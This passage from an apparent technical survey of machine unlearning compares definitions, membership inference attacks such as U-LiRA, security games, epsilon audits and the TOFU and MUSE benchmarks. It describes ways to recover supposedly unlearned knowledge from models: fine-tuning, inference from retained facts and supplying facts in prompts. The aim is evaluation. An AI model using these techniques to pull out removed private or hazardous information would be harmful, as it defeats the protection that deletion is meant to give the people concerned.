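A test that uses a single amount of fine-tuning can miss a large difference between the unlearned model and the reference. Suppose fine-tuning on 20 chemistry texts brings the answer back in the unlearned model, while the reference needs 2,000. Tests with 10 texts and with 5,000 would both miss this difference. It would be better to measure how much fine-tuning is needed to recover the answer, much as Bellare and Goldreich consider the extractor's running time. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes such a measure and proves an upper bound on it for gradient descent. The bound depends on the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and on how hard that loss is to minimise. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

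### Inference from retained facts

A model can lose a fact and keep everything needed to work it out. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but it still states that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They represent the model's knowledge as a graph G of facts with confidence scores. A judge f scores how strongly the graph supports a target fact e, and unlearning succeeds at level γ if

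f(G, e) ≤ γ.

We cannot observe G directly, so Wei and colleagues reconstruct part of it. They take candidate facts from a public knowledge base and ask the unlearned model whether each is true. They keep the facts it affirms with enough confidence, in chains of up to three. Another language model then rates from 0 to 5 how certainly the target follows from these facts alone. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The search misses longer chains and anything outside the knowledge base, so a high rating is stronger evidence that unlearning failed than a low rating is that it succeeded.

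In one case, unlearning left a model uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two facts, although they make it only likely.

Removing such support damages harmless knowledge. In tests on 200 facts with Llama-3-8B, the most effective method lowered the judge's rating by 90% on average, but the model kept its old answers to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts. Among methods that preserved at least 80% of those answers, the best lowered the rating by 58.5%.

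The extraction-based candidate gives a different result for Mount Fuji. A reference model trained without the statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano would still learn about the crater and could make the same inference, so the unlearned model passes. Both models fail under the definition of Wei and colleagues. Their definition suits a developer who wants no one to be able to get the fact from the model, while the candidate suits one who wants to undo the effect of training on it. A developer could bring the two definitions closer by requiring that the reference model never learned about the crater either, but would then have to decide which other facts to exclude.

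### Facts supplied in the prompt

Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a health condition. Bogen and colleagues relate this to "ununlearning", a term from Shumailov and colleagues for cases where a user reintroduces unlearned knowledge in the prompt and the model behaves as if that knowledge had never been removed.

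The candidate definition handles this by letting the attacker use the same prompts on both models. If a prompt contains the answer, both models can repeat it, and the comparison correctly shows no retained knowledge. If a prompt contains half of a method and the unlearned model completes it more often than the reference model can under any prompt within the budget, the unlearned model has retained some of the knowledge. But passing this test doesn't help the person in the example, because the reference model makes the same inference about their health. To prevent that, the developer has to control what the model outputs.

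### What should "unlearning" mean?

Bogen and colleagues call the two aims removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of training data on the parameters, while suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, either through further training or through filters around the model. A model with suppressed outputs may still contain the data, which matters if a law requires deletion. A model retrained without the data may still generate something very similar to it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman also has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains that knowledge even if the model no longer does.

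Later papers use the distinction but define it differently. *Bridge the Gaps* counts only methods that change the model's parameters as unlearning, which excludes filters. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by their designers' intent and says that those intended for removal typically use gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to increase the model's error on the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, classify gradient ascent as suppression because it works by making particular outputs less likely.

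*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead tests what unlearning methods achieve, by trying to restore the forgotten information with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Most approximate methods had only suppressed the information, so a method's intended effect is a poor guide to its actual effect.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They argue that other goals depend on policy. To make a model "forget Stephen King", a developer must decide whether that covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and the training data doesn't determine the answer. They would call such work suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment.

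Triantafillou and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They call deleting listed examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. The two groups agree that these are different problems. The choice of name is a matter of convention, and a paper that states its reference model is clear under either convention.

Deleting data can also remove more than suppression does. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model and later has to remove them. The model could refuse to reproduce those solutions and still solve new problems better than it did before training on them. Yoon and colleagues call this improvement a derived capability. If a model retrained without the solutions lacks it, the unlearned model must lose it too. In the chemistry case, by contrast, the retrained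 model keeps the ability because it can learn it from the other 49 texts.

Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a correctly unlearned model should give the answer if the remaining data contains it, and a developer who wants the model to withhold it has a policy goal rather than an unlearning goal. They also accept that retraining the largest models is often infeasible, and ask researchers in that case to name a substitute, such as the last version saved before training on F, or to make weaker claims. That version would also lack everything the model learned afterwards, so differences between it and the unlearned model might not be due to F.

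### Controlling outputs instead

In October 2026, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* proposed dropping the retrained reference altogether. The developer chooses a rule for which outputs are admissible. An algorithm achieves (α, β)-output control if the unlearned model satisfies

Pr[admissible output on an input of the retained kind] ≥ 1 − α,
Pr[inadmissible output on an input of the forgotten kind] ≥ β.

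The developer can use any mechanism, including filters, and can certify the probabilities from a sample of test inputs. Users get a number they can understand, such as a 1% limit on how often the model reveals private information.

The formula works if "admissible" means "matches the recorded answer", since the model should then be right on retained inputs and wrong on forgotten ones. It doesn't work as written for output that is unwanted on every input, such as toxic language, because if "admissible" means "not toxic", the second condition requires toxic answers on forgotten inputs. The developer would need a separate rule for each kind of input.

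The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If each prompt has a 1% chance of producing a leak, an attacker who sends 100 independent prompts sees at least one leak 63% of the time, and an attacker who chooses prompts carefully may succeed much more often. The paper acknowledges that adversarial probing can break the assumption that test inputs resemble those in use, and suggests statistical methods for shifted data. It also acknowledges that controlling outputs may not satisfy laws about how companies process personal data.

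One of its arguments against indistinguishability fails because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability compares probabilities rather than distances between parameters, and it limits the change in the probability of every output. The argument relies on an experiment in which flipping the signs of some first-layer weights, a change of at most 2% in relative size, lowered the accuracy of five image models by 12% to 82%. This shows that models with similar parameters can behave very differently.

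The argument that a retrained model may itself misbehave is better, though one piece of evidence for it is weak. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, retraining lowered accuracy on forgotten images from 84% to 33%. Each model also listed possible labels using a method designed to include the right one 95% of the time, and the retrained model's lists included it about as often as the original's. A long enough list will include the right label however inaccurate the model is, so this result means little without the lengths of the lists.

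### Information left in the hidden layers

Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set. H and H′ are the internal representations of that text in the original and unlearned models. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures, in bits, how much H reduces uncertainty about Y. They split it as follows:

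I(Y; H) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge,
I(Y; H′) = information found only in the unlearned model + residual knowledge.

Residual knowledge is the information about Y that both models share. If the original model holds 0.9 bits, the unlearned model 0.6 and they share 0.5, then unlearning has removed 0.4 bits and left 0.5. (Hsu and colleagues use the same term for a model's ability to recognise altered copies of forgotten photos.)

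To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues train a simple classifier on each model's representations and require the two classifiers to agree. This gives a lower bound, so a high estimate warns that unlearning may have failed, but a low one can't show that it succeeded. They also cite Fano's inequality to link a classifier's errors to mutual information, but the form they cite never gives a bound above zero for a yes-or-no label. A sharper form gives a useful bound. If half the texts are in the forget set and a classifier is right 90% of the time, the representations hold at least 0.53 bits of information about Y.

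The definition doesn't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. If the forget set is about chemistry and the other texts are about football, any competent model will represent the two sets differently, even if it never trained on the forget set. Perfect retraining could therefore leave a lot of "residual knowledge". Measuring the information shared by the original and a retrained model would show how much to expect.

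Membership in the forget set is also a poor proxy for a fact that appears in many texts. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (2026) instead uses a variable for the concept a response expresses, which is closer to what someone removing knowledge wants to measure.

### Removing a whole distribution

Allouah and colleagues proposed "distributional unlearning", which edits the training data so that it no longer resembles an unwanted kind of data, such as toxic language. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, q₁ that of the data to keep, and p that of the edited data. As Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restate the definition, it requires

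KL(p₁, p) ≥ α and KL(q₁, p) ≤ ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pandey and Kulkarni replace the two numbers with trade-off curves like those in Gaussian certifiability. A statistical test must be able to tell edited data from unwanted data at least as well as one curve specifies, and edited data from wanted data no better than another allows.

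Suppose unwanted, wanted and edited data follow normal distributions with means 0, 3 and 2.5, all with standard deviation 1. If someone sees one sample that is equally likely to be edited or unwanted, their best guess of which it is will be right 89% of the time. If the sample is equally likely to be edited or wanted, their best guess will be right 60% of the time.

The definition helps a developer choose which records to delete when deleting all the unwanted ones is impractical. It constrains only the data, so the developer still has to retrain the model or run an unlearning algorithm afterwards. Pandey and Kulkarni say that it guarantees a higher loss on unwanted data, but their bound on total variation shows only that some function has different averages on edited and unwanted data, so a particular model's loss may not rise.

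Distributional unlearning can also miss a single fact. If one text in a million explains how to make the compound, deleting it changes the distribution by about one part in a million, so the edited data can meet both conditions even if it still contains the text. A model could learn the method from that text. Exact unlearning would remove the text's influence completely, but only if someone had listed it for deletion.

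## What membership inference tests measure

Most unlearning methods for neural networks come without a proof, so researchers usually judge them by attacking the unlearned model. In the common test, the attacker receives a mix of forgotten examples, which the original model trained on, and unseen examples, which were never in the training data. The attacker queries the unlearned model on each example and guesses which kind it is. If the guesses are no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that U worked.

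*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), a typical recent example, compares methods for deleting 10% of the training data from CIFAR-10 models and gives each method two scores. The first is the AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random forgotten example as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The second is the share of forgotten examples the attack correctly flags as training data when it wrongly flags 1% of the unseen ones. Guessing gives 1%. The paper treats lower scores as better on both.

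Researchers test outputs partly because parameters are hard to compare. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that reordering a network's neurons can change its parameters greatly without changing any of its outputs.

### What the test leaves out

Certified removal limits what any attacker can infer from the unlearned model, for every dataset and forget set. A typical membership inference test tries a few attacks on one dataset, usually with a random forget set. A random sample of CIFAR-10 photos contains few of the examples whose deletion matters most, such as a mislabelled cat photo.

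Most of these attacks also use only the model's output probabilities, while a certificate covers anything an attacker could compute from the parameters. The attacker queries the model only on the forgotten examples, so a model could pass the test and still recognise slightly altered copies of forgotten photos, a problem Hsu and colleagues call residual knowledge.

Neither the test nor the certificate covers attacks that use earlier snapshots of the model. In the common membership inference test, the attacker doesn't have the original model, so a good score isn't evidence that unlearning is safe against a differencing attack, which compares the models from before and after unlearning.

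### Why a lower score can be worse

The retrained model, which unlearning is meant to match, doesn't always get the lowest score on a membership inference test. Suppose retrained models give a forgotten cat photo an 80% probability of being a cat, but the unlearned model gives it 2%. An attack that looks for unusually high confidence will label the photo as unseen, which counts as a success for the unlearning method. But anyone who knows how retrained models behave can tell from the 2% that unlearning changed how the model responds to this photo.

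An AUC below 0.5 also indicates leakage. If a method brings the AUC down to 0.3, an attacker can reverse every guess and get 0.7. Some evaluations count how many forgotten examples an attack labels as unseen, which rewards methods that overshoot. Brimhall and colleagues used this kind of overshooting to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

A membership inference attack should score the same on an unlearned model as on a model retrained without the forgotten data, and that score can be above chance. For example, if the forgotten photos all show cats and the unseen ones don't, an attacker can tell them apart even with the retrained model.

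An attack may also fail because it learned a different task from the one evaluators use it for. Many attacks learn to separate ordinary training examples from unseen ones, and evaluators then apply them to forgotten examples, which may resemble neither. *SMI* (2026) derives a bound on the attack's error that includes an extra term for this mismatch. An attack can therefore be accurate on the examples it learned from and still measure unlearning poorly.

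### One rule for every example, or one for each

Hayes and colleagues showed that the common test can make unlearning look much safer than it is. They distinguish population attacks, which apply one rule to every example, from per-example attacks, which use a separate rule for each. Later evaluations have built on their attack or used it as a comparison.

Suppose a model is 97% confident about an easy photo after unlearning it, but would be 90% confident if it had never been trained on that photo. For a hard photo, the figures are 40% and 10%. An attacker who uses the same cut-off for both photos, and guesses that a photo was unlearned whenever the model's confidence is above it, can get at most three of these four cases right. With a cut-off of 93% for the easy photo and 25% for the hard one, the attacker gets all four right.

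Their per-example attack, U-LiRA, adapts a likelihood-ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and others designed for ordinary membership inference. It works like this:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model's training and unlearning on similar data.
2. For a given example, the attacker picks shadow models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and others that never trained on it.
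3. In each shadow model, the attacker finds the probability p of the example's correct label and computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1.
4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from each group.
5. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and guesses the group whose distribution makes it more likely.

For example, suppose the values for one photo have a mean of 3 in the models that unlearned it and 1 in the models that never saw it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the value is about 2.94. This value is 6.6 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, so an attacker who starts at even odds becomes 87% confident that the model has unlearned the photo.

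If the attacker knew the exact distributions of models in the two cases, comparing the observed model's likelihood under each would be the most powerful test possible. U-LiRA approximates this test by reducing the whole model to one number and assuming that number follows a normal distribution.

### 10,240 models for each method

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each unlearning method, they then made 40 copies of every network and unlearned a different random set of 200 images from one class in each copy. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models per method as shadow models and the other half as targets. For every image in the class, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

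They compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they could find, which trains a classifier on the target model's outputs for some of the forgotten and unseen images. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. One of these methods, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on F away from the original model's while keeping its predictions on R close to them. The other fine-tunes the model on R with a penalty that pushes many parameters towards zero.

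For these two methods, U-LiRA's margin over chance was two to three times the population attack's. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, for instance, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may be enough to compare methods, even though it underestimates how much they leak.

The two attacks did about equally well before unlearning, so the gap between them afterward comes from how unlearning changes the outputs. SCRUB, for example, stops when the model's accuracy on F is close to its accuracy on similar unseen images. The two accuracies can be close even when the model has forgotten some images too little and others too much, and a per-example attack detects both errors.

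Every method also made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues also took one image that the attack usually identified and unlearned it in 100 models that differed only in the random order of their minibatches. The attack gave the wrong answer for ten of them. Someone whose photo is in the forget set may therefore be exposed after one run but not another.

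Unlearning also made retained images more exposed. U-LiRA's confidence increased for over half of them with SCRUB and with the sparsity method, and for nearly 70% with another method. This is probably because many methods fine-tune the model on R, which can make it overfit those images. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy during fine-tuning.

### The test on a language model

Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 special ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information (such as Jane Doe's salary) and 100 false or hostile answers. The model memorised all 300. The researchers then unlearned one group at a time, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on retained data.

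Further training did not bring U-LiRA's accuracy below 80% on the personal information or the false answers, although unlearning looked much better under the population attack. On the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply by the second pass through the data, then rose until it was as high as before unlearning. By then the model's error on the forgotten strings was higher than its usual error on strings it had never seen. An evaluator using an attack that checks only for low error would have continued training past the best stopping point.

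These figures may be somewhat too high as a measure of failed unlearning. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 special examples, whereas a model retrained without one group would still have trained on the other two. The attack may have detected some of that difference. Each distribution also came from only ten shadow models.

A method designed to defeat U-LiRA did not do much better. It stopped unlearning each random string once the model's error on that string reached the average for models that were not trained on it. But the errors kept rising, probably because unlearning the other strings lowered the probability the model assigned to random strings in general. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

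### Later attacks

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* uses two per-example attacks. One tests whether an example was unlearned or was never in the training data, and the other tests whether an output comes from an unlearned or a retrained model. The attacks succeeded more often than those in earlier evaluations because they targeted vulnerable examples.

In 2026, *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* examined methods for deleting a whole class of images. Many of these methods passed the standard tests but left subtle traces of the class. Studying how models behave after retraining without the class revealed these traces.

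### A game that retraining always passes

If a retrained model can get a bad score on a test, the test isn't measuring unlearning alone. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct this with a security game, the unlearning sample inference game:

1. The challenger randomly divides the available data into a retain set R, a forget set F and a test set T, with F and T the same size.
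2. The challenger trains a model on R and F, unlearns F, and gives the adversary access to the result.
3. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether the adversary will receive examples from F or from T.
4. The adversary draws as many examples as it likes and guesses which set they come from.

The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" for examples from T and for examples from F, averaged over all possible splits. The advantage runs from 0 to 1 and is twice the distance from one half used for the encryption game. The "unlearning quality" of a method is 1 minus the largest advantage any adversary can achieve.

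Retraining always has an advantage of zero in this game. To see why, take six photos that a retrained model has never seen, and suppose an attack gives them these scores, where 0.5 or more means "forgotten":

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If photos 4, 5 and 6 are the forget set and 1, 2 and 3 are the test set, the attack is right about four of the six. The retrained model can't hold any information about these photos, so this result doesn't show a leak. Swapping the two sets changes neither the retrained model nor the scores, but the attack is then right about only two photos. Its average accuracy over both splits is exactly half. Every split can be swapped this way, so any bias toward particular photos cancels out in the average.

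Subtracting the retrained model's score on a single split can still miss a leak. Suppose an imperfect method raises the score of every forgotten photo by 0.1. If it forgets photos 4, 5 and 6, no score crosses 0.5, and the attack is right about four photos, just as with retraining. The leak shows up only when photo 2 is forgotten, because its score then rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Averaged over both splits, the advantage is 1/6.

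Trying every split would take far too much computation, so Tu and colleagues use a "swap test" with only two: a random split and the same split with F and T exchanged. The advantage for retraining is still zero.

Two independent random splits can't replace a swap test. Suppose the first split forgets photos 1, 2 and 3 and tests 4, 5 and 6, while the second forgets 1, 2 and 4 and tests 3, 5 and 6. Photos 1 and 2 are in the forget set both times, and photos 5 and 6 are in the test set both times. An adversary with a list of these four photos and their sets can ignore the model, keep drawing until one of them appears, and always be right. Its advantage would be 1 even against retraining. In a swap test, every photo is in the forget set once and in the test set once, so such a list is useless. A real attacker wouldn't have the list, but an attack that learns from only a few splits could pick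 up similar shortcuts.

### How the methods scored

Tu and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data as the forget set. The table compares unlearning quality, where 1 is best, with the AUC of a plain membership inference attack.

| Method | Unlearning quality | AUC of plain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.512 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 | 0.756 |
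| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.675 |
| Saliency unlearning | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Gradient ascent on F | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.576 | 0.752 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.574 | 0.753 |

A model that has unlearned nothing still scores 0.587, because the best available attack was right only about 71% of the time. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of current attacks. Their theory allows an adversary to combine evidence from many examples, but existing attacks test each example separately. A better attack could only lower these scores, so they are upper limits on a method's true quality.

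The two measures also disagree about selective synaptic dampening. It has the best quality of any approximate method, but the plain attack has a higher AUC against it than against any other method, or even with no unlearning. Tu and colleagues support their ranking by noting that this method is the most recent of those they tested, which is weak evidence that it unlearns best.

The game covers only random forget sets. If someone deletes a whole class, or all of one person's photos, F and T no longer contain similar examples, and the proof that retraining scores zero doesn't apply.

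### A bound that says nothing above 1.1

Tu and colleagues also prove that if U achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal, then

advantage ≤ 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

With a negligible δ, the limit on the advantage is about 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.49 at ε = 0.5. It reaches 1 at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No advantage can be greater than 1, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out for larger ε.

Tu and colleagues offer experiments in support of the theorem, but these use values of ε far above this. They trained models with differential privacy at ε = 50, 150 and 600 and did no unlearning. Quality fell from 0.972 to 0.960 to 0.932 as ε rose, and was 0.587 without differential privacy. Weaker privacy went with lower quality, but the results can't test the theorem, because it allows any quality from 0 to 1 at these settings. Those values of ε also apply to a single example, and by group privacy the value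 for a whole forget set is much larger.

### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

The success of an attack gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attacker receives either an unlearned or a retrained model. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the probability that the attacker answers "unlearned" when the model is unlearned, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the probability of the same answer when the model is retrained. Certified removal requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

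ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If an attack detects 10% of unlearned models with 1% false alarms and δ is tiny, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The same attack is right only 54.5% of the time overall, which looks close to guessing, and that accuracy alone would show only that ε is at least 0.18. This is a good reason to report an attack's detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

The formula requires retrained models, but the common test measures false alarms by giving unseen examples to the unlearned model. If the forgotten and unseen examples come from the same random draw, the test would flag both at the same rate on a retrained model, which links the hit rate to the false alarm rate. But this comparison goes from the unlearned model to the retrained one and back, and each step allows a factor of e^ε. With δ = 0, a 10% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate in the common test therefore show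 only that ε is at least about 1.15.

Evaluators also estimate the rates from a limited number of trials. Even if an attack makes no mistakes in 100,000 trials with each kind of model, the false-alarm rate could still be about 4 in 100,000, so evaluators can't conclude that ε is above about 10.2.

A failed attack puts no upper bound on how much information about the forgotten data remains, because a better attack may exist. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the values for a forgotten image form two separate clusters. U-LiRA, which models the values as a single normal distribution, was right about 58% of the time, while a version that didn't rely on any particular shape was right almost 80% of the time on the same data.

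Tests can also miss rare events. Suppose a pattern appears in one in a million unlearned models but only one in a billion retrained models. With δ = 0, ε must then be at least 6.9, yet an evaluator who trains 1,000 models will almost certainly not see the pattern. Even a perfect estimate for one dataset and forget set wouldn't cover the others, and a certificate must cover them all.

### The NeurIPS competition

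The 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, ranked entries partly by estimates of ε. For each forgotten example, the organisers compared the outputs of many unlearned models with those of many retrained ones. They tried several attacks and converted the error rates of the most successful one into an ε for that example. Entries scored higher when these values were small, and the score also depended on the unlearned models' accuracy relative to the retrained ones.

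This method is closer to certified removal than the common test, because it compares unlearned models with retrained ones and tests each example separately. But the final score averaged over examples, so an entry could do well overall and still expose a few people badly. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate attack for every forgotten example, so Tu and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

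Many of the top entries kept the early layers of the network and either fine-tuned the later ones on R or retrained them from scratch. Hayes and colleagues note that the early layers may still hold memorised information about F. In their tests, one method that fine-tuned only the last layers did little to protect most forgotten images.

### Auditing claims of unlearning

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turn attacks into lower bounds on ε that hold with 95% confidence. Their auditor can run A and U as often as it likes, and it knows the starting parameters and the order of the training batches, but not the noise that the algorithms add. The audit works as follows:

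1. Divide the candidate forget data into batches and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the chosen half and the retained data, then unlearn the chosen half.
3. Give the auditor the unlearned model. The auditor guesses which batches were in the chosen half, and may skip those it is unsure about.
4. Repeat this several times and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

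The auditor doesn't need retrained models. Whichever half was chosen, retraining would use the same retained data, so each unlearned model must be within ε of the same reference. Any two of them must then be within 2ε of each other, so the auditor halves the result.

Many pieces of weak evidence can together give a very large lower bound on ε. In the tests on CIFAR-100, each batch was a single image, and the auditor made guesses about 3,000 of the 4,500 images. Someone guessing at random has a chance of less than 10^−26 of getting 60% of 3,000 guesses right, so an auditor who reliably does this shows that ε is roughly 30 or more. This ε describes the forget set as a whole, so it isn't comparable with an estimate for one example.

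The table shows lower bounds for three methods on CIFAR-100 and on a model trained on the text of Shakespeare's plays.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on R | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on F, then fine-tuning on R | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

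Gradient ascent leaked heavily on CIFAR-100 but almost undetectably on Shakespeare, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. Results also depend on the choice of forget set, which changed the bound for the Newton-style method from 142.5 to 10.

The proof behind that method's certificate assumes a convex loss, which the network in the experiment doesn't have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues regard the result as the clearest demonstration of what their audit can do. But 142.5 is a bound for δ = 0, which Gaussian noise can never satisfy, so it doesn't rule out a certificate with a positive δ. Simpler evidence that the method failed is that, after unlearning a random forget set, the model still classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly but only 51% of new ones. A retrained model should do about equally well on both.

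The audit detected almost no leakage from model clipping, a method that keeps the parameters within a fixed range and adds noise, and whose proof does cover such networks. The lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which permits nearly any leak. Either the method leaks far less than its proof allows, or the audit was too weak to detect the leakage.

The design of the audit makes the second explanation hard to exclude. For certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used only six large batches and 100 runs. By their formula, even an auditor who guessed every batch correctly in every run would have established an ε of only about 3.2. They also attacked the parameters directly on a simple convex problem, with many more trials, and obtained bounds closer to the certificates, at 0.39 for a certified ε of 1 and 2.5 for a certified ε of 10.

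## What language-model unlearning benchmarks measure

The strongest membership tests compare hundreds of models trained with and without the forgotten examples, and few researchers have the compute to do that for a language model. Most instead use a benchmark, which supplies a forget set, a list of questions and a way to score the answers. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) lists TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited.

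TOFU and MUSE come with a retrained model, but WMDP does not. Researchers make the retrained model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on all the benchmark's texts except F, rather than training from scratch. The original model is another copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on all the texts, including F. The retrained model is a fair reference as long as F was not already in the pretraining data.

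### TOFU

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, all generated by GPT-4. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which makes 40, 200 or 400 questions. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction. The evaluator takes a paraphrase of that answer and five wrong answers in the same form, such as "romance", and computes

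truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased right answer,

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.12 on average. Its ratio is 0.2. A retrained model has to guess, so it might give 0.25 and 0.24, a ratio of 0.96.

The evaluator computes this ratio for every question in F, with both the unlearned and the retrained model, and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each cut-off, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that lies below it, and the test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. TOFU's "forget quality" is the test's p-value, the probability of a D at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A higher value counts as better. A separate utility score covers the remaining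 authors, real authors and general facts.

Suppose that with 40 questions, 20 of the retrained model's ratios and 28 of the unlearned model's are below 0.8, and that no other cut-off gives a larger gap. Then D is 28/40 − 20/40 = 0.2. With n questions, the p-value is roughly

p ≈ 2 · e^(−nD²).

| Questions in F | p-value when D = 0.2 | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
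| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

An unlearned model with the same gap passes the test easily with 40 questions but fails by a wide margin with 400. Yet if the true proportions of ratios below 0.8 are 50% for a retrained model and 70% for an unlearned one, an attacker who knows this can count the low ratios on 40 independent questions and correctly tell which model it is about 90% of the time.

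A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that such a test can show that two distributions differ, but not that they match. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the distributions differ by at least some margin, and checks whether the data contradict it. Even with a perfect match (D = 0), 40 questions would rule out only gaps above about 0.30, and ruling out gaps above 0.1 would take about 370 questions.

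*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set, close to the maximum of 1. Forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions, a p-value of 0.99 corresponds to an observed gap of 0.1. The true gap could easily be larger.

Maini and colleagues also ran the test on models whose history they knew. The table gives the p-values for Llama-2-7B.

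| Model compared with the retrained one | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^−15 | 10^−19 |
| Pretrained only, never saw any of the authors | 0.165 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The pretrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors but still fails at the usual threshold of 0.05 on the two larger sets. A test of indistinguishability should give this result, because the retrained model learned from the other authors what answers in this dataset are usually like, and the pretrained model did not. A low p-value therefore doesn't always indicate retained knowledge.

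The test is also lenient in several ways. It assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, which tends to make the gap smaller than it would be for independent samples. It does not track which question each ratio came from, so forgetting one author too much and another too little can cancel out, as with SCRUB's stopping rule. And it compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, not the distributions they come from. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this last point and warn that a model that outputs gibberish may pass while violating (ε, δ)-indistinguishability for any reasonably small ε and δ. They rely on the utility score to catch such models.

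### MUSE

*MUSE*, the Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses models fine-tuned on real text, namely BBC news articles published after the pretrained model's release and the Harry Potter books. Two of its scores measure memorisation. For the verbatim score, the model continues a forgotten passage from its opening, and for the knowledge score, it answers questions about the passage. Both scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the output shares, in the same order, with the true text.

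The third is a leakage score, based on a membership inference attack that tries to separate forgotten texts from unseen ones:

leakage = (AUC on the unlearned model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model.

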